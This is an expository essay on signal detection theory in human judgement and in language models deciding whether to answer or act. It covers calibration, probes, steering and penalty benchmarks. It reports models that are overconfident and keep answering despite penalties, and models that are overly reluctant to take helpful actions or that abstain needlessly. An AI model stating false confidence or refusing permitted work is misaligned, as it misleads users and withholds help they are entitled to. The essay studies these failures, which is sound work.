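Von Winterfeldt and Edwards attribute people's incomplete adjustment to the payoffs. They show that average winnings usually change little when the criterion is near its best value. By their calculation, when the two kinds of right answer have equal payoffs, setting the criterion one standard deviation from the best value reduces winnings by about 10% or less. A person who adjusts the criterion by trial and error would have little reason to continue once the winnings stopped noticeably improving.

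The dots experiment shows how little is at stake. Its best criterion of 0.69 implies a *d′* of about 1.6, and for a person with that sensitivity the reward messages work out as follows:

| Criterion | Average points per trial | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the rewards) | 1.57 | 78.7% |
| 0.19 (the median volunteer) | 1.62 | 78.3% |
| 0.69 (the best criterion) | 1.67 | 73.7% |

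The median volunteer shifted their criterion 28% of the way to the optimum and still earned about half of the extra points available. Shifting all the way would have added 3% to their winnings.

The flatness of the curve can explain why people settle for a poor criterion. Later experiments gave this idea some support by showing that observers come closer to the optimum when the task makes the curve steeper. But flatness can't explain why people respond better to likelihoods than to rewards. In the dots experiment, the two curves have the same shape, because at every criterion, making one side worth three times as much yields twice as many points as making it three times as likely. Observers also got no feedback on each answer, so they couldn't have improved their criterion by trial and error.

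The table also suggests another explanation. Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people want to be right as well as to win points. Favouring the more likely side improves both accuracy and score, but favouring a side only because it earns more points means giving some answers that are probably wrong. The criterion that earns the most points would lower the typical volunteer's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the median volunteer gave up less than half a percentage point. Zheng and colleagues mention the wish to be right as the usual explanation for the gap between how people respond to rewards and to likelihoods, and it fits the data well. But it doesn't explain why people also under-adjust to base rates, where being right and winning points don't conflict.

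People may also misjudge how good their evidence is. Kubovy describes an observer who is ideal except for misjudging the two distributions, and shows that overly extreme probability judgements lead to a criterion too close to neutral. For example, under the formula, a listener whose true *d′* is 1 should move the criterion by 1.10 when β is 3, but will move it by only 0.55 if they believe that *d′* is 2. An overconfident listener who takes the payoffs fully into account will therefore look like someone who half ignores them. Other researchers, cited by Rahnev and Denison, suggest that people distort probabilities in general, treating small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

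*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* tested this kind of explanation with two versions of the same task. In one, people chose between two categories, and in the other they set the cut-off directly. If they fell short only because they had the wrong idea of the distributions or the base rates, they should have fallen equally short in both. They fell short in both, but by more when choosing between categories. The paper suggests that some of the shortfall comes from a poor decision rule such as probability matching, in which a person who thinks one option has a 75% chance of being right picks it 75% of the time instead of always.

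In recognition memory tasks, where people judge whether they have seen an item before, they may use an even cruder rule to set their criterion. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes an analysis that favoured a "range" model, in which people estimate the strongest and weakest memories they are likely to encounter and put the criterion somewhere between them, without considering payoffs.

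These explanations are compatible, and probably more than one is true. A wish to be right best explains why people shift their criterion less for payoffs than for base rates, but we need overconfidence or a poor rule to explain why they also shift too little for base rates. The reward curve is flat near the best criterion, which helps explain why people don't correct either problem.

Under-adjustment can, however, do serious harm when the stakes are high. If the penalty for a false alarm rises from 3 points to 99, the best criterion for the listener with a *d′* of 2 is 2.30, which loses 95 points over the 200 bursts. A listener who moves only halfway there loses about 212, more than twice the 100 points lost by never saying yes. At a penalty of 3, moving halfway loses 54 points, compared with 51 for the best criterion. Under-adjusting therefore makes little difference at the programmer's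 stakes but a large one at the nurse's. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards make a related point about scale, that 1% of a billion-dollar decision is still ten million dollars.

### Choosing whether to answer

Unlike the listeners in these experiments, who must say yes or no, someone trying to remember a fact can also decline to answer. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) propose that a person first judges how likely a remembered answer is to be right (monitoring), then decides whether to report it (control). They found that people who could withhold answers were substantially more accurate than people who had to answer everything, but withholding usually meant reporting fewer correct facts. The size of both effects depended on how strong the incentive for accuracy was and how well people could monitor their own memory.

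Signal detection theory can also describe this. The two curves now represent a person's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Reporting a right answer is a hit and reporting a wrong one is a false alarm, so *d′* measures how well a person tells their right answers from their wrong ones. For a penalty of λ, β is λ times the ratio of wrong answers to right ones.

*No Special K!* (2007) applied this version of the theory to the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants gained 1 point for each right answer and lost either 0.25 or 4 points for each error, which set the threshold at 20% or 80%, respectively. The experimenters also asked participants for their best guess on every question they had left blank, which showed how many blanks had avoided an error.

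The next table shows why Koriat and Goldsmith's two factors need each other. It assumes a person who would get 50 of 100 questions right if forced to answer them all, and who sets the best possible criterion for each penalty:

| Ability to tell right answers from wrong | Right / wrong answers given at penalty 0.25 | Right / wrong answers given at penalty 4 | Score at penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
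| None (*d′* = 0) | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Moderate (*d′* = 1) | 49 / 41 | 9 / 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Good (*d′* = 2) | 48 / 19 | 31 / 2 | 22 |

All three people know the same number of answers and respond perfectly to the penalty. At a penalty of 0.25, they report almost the same number of correct answers. At a penalty of 4, the person with good monitoring can still report 31 correct answers, while the person with moderate monitoring has to skip nearly every question and scores barely more than someone who answers none. A strong incentive makes people more accurate, but how many correct answers they withhold depends on their monitoring.

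People can also give a vaguer answer, which the SAT doesn't allow. Someone unsure whether a battle took place in 1853 or 1855 can say "in the 1850s", which is less informative but much more likely to be true. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to this choice, which they call control of grain size. Their preliminary results indicated that people use it strategically, balancing the demands for accuracy and information. A study that allows only exact answers or silence can't measure this, and its results may make people look rash or unhelpful when they would have given a sensible, less precise answer.

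### When nobody announces the costs

In nearly all of this research, the experimenter tells people the payoffs. There is much less evidence on whether they shift their criterion when they have to infer the payoffs from the situation.

*Conversational pragmatics* comes closest to testing this for withheld answers. It varied the social context in which people chose whether to report or withhold their answers to four-option questions. The context affected their choices on hard questions. The authors had reasoned that it might matter only for questions of medium difficulty, because people would report nearly all of the easy answers and withhold most of the hard ones. They suggest that people may feel the pressure to be accurate or informative more strongly when a question is difficult.

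People were also badly overconfident on those questions. They gave themselves about a 50% chance of being right but were right about 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The result is evidence that people infer something about unstated stakes from the setting and change their behaviour in response. It provides little evidence about whether they change it by the right amount, because the costs were only implied and there was no correct criterion to compare theirs with.

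People can also learn payoffs from experience. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* describes earlier recognition memory experiments in which experimenters gave biased feedback. People became more willing to say they had seen an item before when they were praised for wrongly saying so about new items, and less willing when they were praised for failing to recognise old ones. They didn't notice the bias. A criterion can evidently shift without people deliberately calculating payoffs, but this kind of learning takes many trials, so people can't rely on it in a situation they haven't met before.

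Medical screening seems a natural test because radiologists don't need to be told that a missed tumour matters. Rahnev and Denison review work by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that even trained doctors and airport security screeners miss too many targets in visual searches where the aim is to miss almost none. Several attempts to make observers slow down or make fewer motor errors did not solve the problem. But observers searched for longer and missed fewer targets after a block of trials in which targets were common and they received feedback.

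This doesn't show that people ignore very serious consequences when they are unstated, because targets in screening are rare, and rarity should make an observer less willing to report one. Suppose that 1 scan in 200 shows a tumour. The base rates alone then give a β of 199, so a miss would have to be 199 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the criterion back to the midpoint. A doctor who misses many tumours may be responding strongly to the harm of a miss and even more strongly to the rarity of tumours. The doctor may also stop looking too soon, which is a failure of search, not of the criterion. The remedy that worked changed how often targets appeared, without changing the consequences of missing one. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experimenter would need to show the same scans, at the same prevalence, to doctors with different beliefs about the consequences.

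People in an experiment may even have their own reasons to avoid one kind of error more than the other. In many detection tasks, observers say "no" more than half the time although the signal is present on half the trials. Rahnev and Denison suggest that some may regard a false alarm as worse than a miss because claiming to have seen something that wasn't there could look like lying. This is speculative, and they point out that unequal spread in the two curves would produce the same pattern. If it is true, some apparent errors are correct responses given preferences the experimenter didn't know about.

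### Direction, size and sensitivity

These experiments offer three measurements for judging any decision-maker facing changing stakes, including a language model. The simplest is whether the criterion moves in the right direction. People nearly always pass this test, but so would someone who merely reacts to the mention of money. Raising the reward for every correct answer from 1 cent to 3 cents leaves β unchanged, so it should not move the criterion. Rahnev and Denison report that larger rewards or punishments nevertheless make observers more willing to say they have detected something. A good test of direction therefore needs a control in which the stakes grow but their ratio stays the same.

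The size of the shift is more informative. Researchers can compare results across tasks by dividing the actual shift by the best one. For people judging dots at a payoff ratio of 3, the result was about a third. That figure describes human performance on one simple task with trivial rewards, and is a poor target for a nurse or an assistant advising one. The best shift also depends on *d′*, so two observers who face the same payoffs and shift by the same amount may have made quite different fractions of their best shifts.

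Sensitivity has to be measured alongside the criterion, because worse performance can look like a shift in criterion. Suppose the listener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms faces a new penalty of 3 points for a false alarm, and hits then fall to 60% while false alarms stay at 16%. The formula gives a criterion of 0.37, which looks like an appropriate move towards 0.55, but *d′* has dropped from 2 to 1.25. The listener now misses more signals without avoiding any false alarms, and the total penalty has risen from 63.5 points to about 88.

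In theory, changing the payoffs should not affect *d′*. Some of the studies that von Winterfeldt and Edwards collected found it stable, while others found noticeable changes. Zheng and colleagues found a small drop. *d′* fell by 0.08 to 0.24 (95% confidence interval) when a message offering unequal rewards came before the dots, and by 0.23 to 0.41 when a message about likelihoods came first. It generally fell more for people who shifted their criterion further.

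Measured sensitivity probably falls because people can't hold a shifted criterion steady. If the criterion varies from trial to trial, their responses become less consistent, which lowers the calculated *d′*. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that enough variation to make a true *d′* of 2.0 look like 1.4 would reduce a person's winnings by less than 10%. A modest fall in measured sensitivity is therefore normal when people respond to stakes, even if their perception hasn't changed.

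## Whether models know their chance of being right and use it

To decide when to answer, an assistant needs a confidence signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Without one, it gains little even if it adjusts perfectly to the penalty for wrong answers. The signal also has to affect the decision, because a model could contain an accurate estimate of its chance of being right and ignore it when deciding whether to answer.

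Researchers usually judge these signals by two measures, AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC measures sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve model, a *d′* of 1 (the person with moderate monitoring in the SAT example) corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a *d′* of 2 to 0.92. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers with similar confidence.

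### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which works even when a company keeps the model's internals private. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-option questions and had them give a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% every time scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

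Some newer models are still badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 123 answers for which GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. The model would gain an average of 0.85 points per answer if its stated confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.71. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

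A model can overestimate its chances of being right and still rank questions usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model gave itself a 61.7% chance on average but solved nine, or 10.3%. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. An assistant using 75% as its threshold would have attempted those 17 expecting to solve about 13 or more. A mathematician could still use the ranking to decide where to spend computing time, although nine successes are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

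The confidence that small models state often doesn't even rank their right answers above their wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Output probabilities

Researchers can also read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. That probability reflects both how likely the answer is to be true and how natural its wording is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, compared correct answers from the answer key with three small models' own wrong answers. In most conditions, the models assigned their own wrong answers a higher probability than the correct ones.

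The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and measured its probability in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The probability's AUROC averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so the choice of context determined which method looked better.

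A third option, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". Early work found P(True) fairly well calibrated in large models, but recent results are mixed. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 in three models. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) studied, P(True) ranked answers well. It changed mainly when the user put forward a wrong answer, and hardly at all when the user asked again or agreed.

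Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree often works better than asking how confident it is. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three methods on 1,500 SimpleQA questions, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, P(True) had 0.596, and the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer had 0.825. However, measuring agreement requires many more answers, and agreement isn't a consistent probability. On 31% of two-step questions, the model's confidence fell when the researchers supplied the first step, even though that can only make a question easier.

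### Internal activations

The remaining method is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the activations whether an answer will be right. It can do this before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success on other knowledge questions better than the models' own stated predictions did, and low probe scores tended to coincide with replies of "I don't know". In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone.

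Probes of a model's activations don't always separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found almost identical AUROCs on forecasting questions, 0.756 for a probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. But the probe was trained on labelled outcomes, which may explain some of its advantage. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used an internal estimate of accuracy to adjust a model's stated confidence, which improved its calibration four to seven times.

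Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether probes could predict when a model's verdict on a program was right. Their best probe on Qwen3-Coder beat output confidence by 0.11 AUROC, and by 0.09 when the programming language changed. The advantage did not consistently carry over to another model, gpt-oss, or to a different benchmark.

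Many of these AUROCs are below 0.76, the AUROC of the person with moderate monitoring. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may never use it when deciding whether to answer.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA into four-option questions and analysed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their results cover only models that already used the option to abstain. The models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first.

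In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option, correcting for overconfidence with a constant fitted on another 1,000 questions. The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for this measure, but a supplementary table calculated on the test questions reports 0.746. The researchers also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They collected both measures before the model could abstain, so the choice to abstain couldn't affect them.

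In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, how easy it was to find relevant text in Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording.

The paper puts GPT-4o's indifference point, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77%. However, the paper's coefficients for a model using confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or 56%, so the figure is uncertain. It also reflects the prompt, which said that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

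GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective. Compared with Phase 1, it gave about 34 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 23 fewer wrong ones. That change improves the score only if the penalty is above about 1.5. At the programmer's penalty of 3, the model would score −10 per hundred questions, still below the always-abstain baseline.

Phase 3 tested cause and effect by steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. This requires access to the activations, so the researchers used Gemma. To get the pattern, they took 25 correct answers that were far more probable than the abstention option and 25 that were only slightly more probable, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They then added or subtracted the pattern at different strengths on 500 new questions.

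Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering, which implies that the extra answers Gemma gave in the second case were right about half the time.

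### Changed confidence or changed policy

Steering could have reduced abstention by making Gemma more confident or by lowering the confidence it needed before answering. Kumaran and colleagues separated these two explanations with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible intermediate causes.

They measured the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. They measured the change in policy by fitting curves relating confidence to abstention, with and without steering, and comparing them at the same confidence. Each unit of steering raised the confidence measure by 0.11, and each unit of that measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product of these effects, calculated before rounding, is −0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The change in policy accounted for 26.2% of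 the total.

The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the confidence measure includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained when abstaining was more probable than any answer. The measure is therefore nearly the same as the decision itself. If steering only made Gemma less likely to abstain, without making it more confident in its answers, the measure would still rise. A cleaner test would apply the same steering in Phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, and check whether its confidence in its answers rose.

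In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for output probability. But stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. This complicates the idea that models abstain because they can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

### Following a required confidence

In Phase 4, the researchers prompted the model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to answer only if the estimate was above a required level. They varied this level from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model declined more often as the required level rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it declined. In GPT-4o, the two effects were similar in size (1.03 and 1.09 in standardised units).

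The models did not follow the instruction exactly. If they had, a model that was 80% confident would have switched from answering to abstaining when the required confidence passed 80%. The last column below gives the required confidence at which each model was indifferent between the two. "Scale" is how many points the required confidence must rise to offset a one-point rise in the model's own confidence, and it should be 1.

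| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Scale in Phase 4 | Required level at which 80% confidence leaves it indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | 67% |

The last column leaves out the fitted effect of question difficulty, which is the same as assuming the hardest questions. DeepSeek looks nearly perfect under that assumption, but at average difficulty its coefficients raise its figure to about 96%, which would make it too willing to answer.

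GPT-4o also switched very gradually between answering and abstaining. For an answer with 80% confidence, the fitted curve implies that it would abstain 18% of the time for the pub quiz (threshold 0%), 72% for the programmer (75%) and 85% for the nurse (99%). It should abstain only for the nurse. So GPT-4o was right to abstain more often at higher thresholds, but it hardly distinguished the programmer from the nurse. The extra caution also did little for accuracy, which rose among the answers it gave by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the threshold.

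Gemma's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the required level reached 80%, and the level had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a required level of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase with which Gemma abstained every time at that level, so the table shows what Gemma can do with a favourable prompt.

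### Separating sensitivity from the criterion

Cacioli tested whether temperature or a system prompt could shift a model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is. Over 168,000 trials with three small models, raising it moved the criterion but also changed the AUROC, partly because the models gave different answers. Neither a system prompt urging caution nor one urging boldness produced a graded shift. The cautious prompt made two models decline 8.0% and 10.6% of questions, and their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

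Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the two separately for a related decision, whether to take an action. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously damp one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. Pairing each tool with each room gives four questions that require the same knowledge but don't all have the same answer.

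A fixed rule scores the evidence for acting by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. If *v* is the room's distance from normal and *m* is the change the tool makes, the score is |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|. A very dry room is at −2, and a humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, for a score of +2. A dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, for a score of −3. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" replies at each score. The slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion. A criterion above zero means the model is too reluctant to act.

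They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.58 in the 32-billion one. With reasoning turned off, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were conservative. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so models of the same size can be reluctant or eager.

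Some of the models' reluctance came from a preference for the word "No". The researchers found this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. The preference explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models they checked. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers accounted for it.

Models also responded to whether an action would help but not to how much it would help. None said "Yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. A perfect model would show the same pattern, because "Yes" is correct for any improvement. But the median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions, so it had room to say "Yes" more often when the benefit was larger.

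### Moving the criterion

Dong and colleagues then steered five models towards saying "Yes" and tested them on When2Call, a benchmark about when to use software tools. The largest shift was in Mistral Small, whose rate of tool use rose from 37% to 55% while its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both checks that the effect was specific to this kind of steering.

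The researchers also made the change permanent by distillation, training each model to imitate a steered copy of itself. Results on FLIPACT questions kept out of training were:

| Model | Sensitivity before → after | Criterion before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
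| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. A further test ruled out more than a small change for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity in all four models, raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, and moved the criterion close to zero.

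The distilled models also became more likely to act on six other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where a model should act and cases where it should hold back, rose by up to 6 points where a model had initially acted too rarely. It usually fell or stayed about the same where the model had acted too often. Much of the shift on FLIPACT was a new preference for "Yes", but that preference can't fully explain the change, because on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the two models tested shifted further than copies trained only to favour "Yes".

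A model's criterion on one test is a poor predictor of its criterion on another. Across 18 models, the correlation between criteria on FLIPACT and When2Call was −0.01. Moving a model's criterion in one setting can still change it in many others.

### Why a movable criterion is not enough

These experiments concern the last two of the four steps in answering according to the stakes. Models can estimate their chance of being right to some extent, though their estimates are often better for ranking answers than for measuring probability. Confidence also predicts when models abstain, and requiring a certain level of confidence can change how often they abstain. But the prompt in Phase 4 supplied the threshold, so it did not test the first two steps. RiskEval, the test from Wang and colleagues, specifies a penalty instead of a threshold.

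A model's threshold for answering does not by itself show what produced it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models differ because some implicitly treat errors as worse than needless abstentions, but any threshold can be described as a penalty for errors. A model could have an indifference point of 77% because it correctly applied a penalty of about 3.3, because training had made it cautious, or because the prompt had told it to be safe.

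The steering results have the same limitation. Researchers changed the activations while the penalty for an error stayed fixed, and the models became more or less willing to answer or act. An engineer could use this method to make an assistant decline the nurse's question, but the assistant would also decline more of the pub quiz team's questions. Only an experiment that changes the penalty and nothing else can show that a model shifts its criterion because of the stakes. Steering could then help explain the shift by showing whether a higher penalty changes the same activations that make the model more cautious.

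## Tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer

In the simplest experiment of this kind, researchers state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, vary its size, and count how often the model declines. Without a stated penalty, the model has to guess how confident it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A stated penalty sets a specific threshold. If an error loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

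### Adding a penalty to existing benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues want developers to state the scoring rule in each question of the benchmarks they already compete on. Leaderboards rarely include tests for made-up answers, so a new one would have little influence compared with the established benchmarks. Once the rule is stated, the same question can appear with several penalties, and a good model has to score well at all of them. At a penalty of zero, the prompt includes an instruction to guess when unsure, so a model that would otherwise decline no longer has lower plain accuracy than one that always guesses.

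Telling GPT-5-mini how it would be scored changed how often it declined to answer. When Kalai and colleagues gave it the SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, it declined 63.2% of them and got 16.0% right. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, which put it ahead of o4-mini. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, but only about 6 of those were right. GPT-5-mini had been right to withhold most of those answers, but doing so had lowered its score on the usual accuracy measure.

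Stating the scoring rule can therefore greatly change how often a model abstains. But a prompt that tells the model to guess only requires it to follow an instruction. When wrong answers carry a penalty, the model has to weigh that penalty against its chance of being right.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompt expressed each threshold as credit for abstaining, such as 75% of the credit for a right answer. A small check with penalties instead of credit suggested similar performance. (The article calls the OpenAI model GPT-5, but the guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists it as GPT-5.2.)

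The table compares the models' scores at a penalty of 1 with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Declined, rule not stated | Score at penalty 1, rule not stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
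| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, and Grok 4 gained the most. Kalai and colleagues also report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, which is the right response to higher stakes.

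The stated penalties did not make the models decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro came close to zero at a penalty of 3. Without a stated rule, about 72% of its answers were right, and it needed just over 75% to score above zero. It could have reached that by declining about 14 more questions in every hundred, even if half of the withheld answers had been right.

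Kalai and colleagues interpret a negative score as overconfidence, which would be enough to cause one. A model that believes each answer is 95% likely to be right will answer when the penalty is 3, and will lose points overall if only 70% are right. But a model with accurate confidence would also lose points if it gave the penalty too little weight. To tell these two causes apart, an experimenter needs to know how confident the model was.

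The models' own answers did contain some of the missing information. The safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, improved all four models' scores at every stated penalty. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues collected both the model's decision to answer or abstain and its confidence. In their test, RiskEval, they tell the model that it is "a careful expert test-taker" and that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "ABSTAIN" earns 0. They then ask for its best answer and a numerical confidence. The penalty ranges from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold ranges from 9% to 99%, but the prompt never includes the threshold. A separate model call extracts the decision and the confidence from the reply, and another grades the answer.

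They tested ten models, many of them smaller or cheaper versions such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on three benchmarks of very different difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert questions from dozens of fields, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems. They used only 128 questions at each penalty for HLE and GSM8K. But on HLE, a good policy would go from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything as the penalty rose, a change far larger than the sampling error.

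RiskEval has three main measures of the decisions:

- Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the rule "answer if stated confidence is at least λ/(1+λ)".
- Normalised regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold, counted only when the decision breaks that rule. A model that answers at 50% confidence when the penalty is 10 has a regret of 0.41, because the threshold is 91%.
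- Normalised utility is the average score actually earned, divided by 1 + λ. This works out as coverage × (accuracy − threshold), the same quantity as Moon's gain over always abstaining, so a policy that never answers gets 0.

The first two measures are calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate, and only utility depends on whether the answers were right. A badly overconfident model can therefore have no regret and still lose heavily.

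The models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply from 10 upwards. This drop can occur without any change in behaviour, because a model that answers everything follows the rule when the threshold is low and breaks it when the threshold is high. Stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true.

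Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain if the stated confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

### One model on three benchmarks

The table gives averages for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model tested, over penalties of 10 and above, as an example of what these measures can and can't reveal. The last column shows the utility it would have had if the experimenters had afterwards applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

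| Benchmark | Average stated confidence | Decisions matching the threshold | Utility from its own decisions | Utility with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | 81% | 2% | 0.005 | 0.002 |

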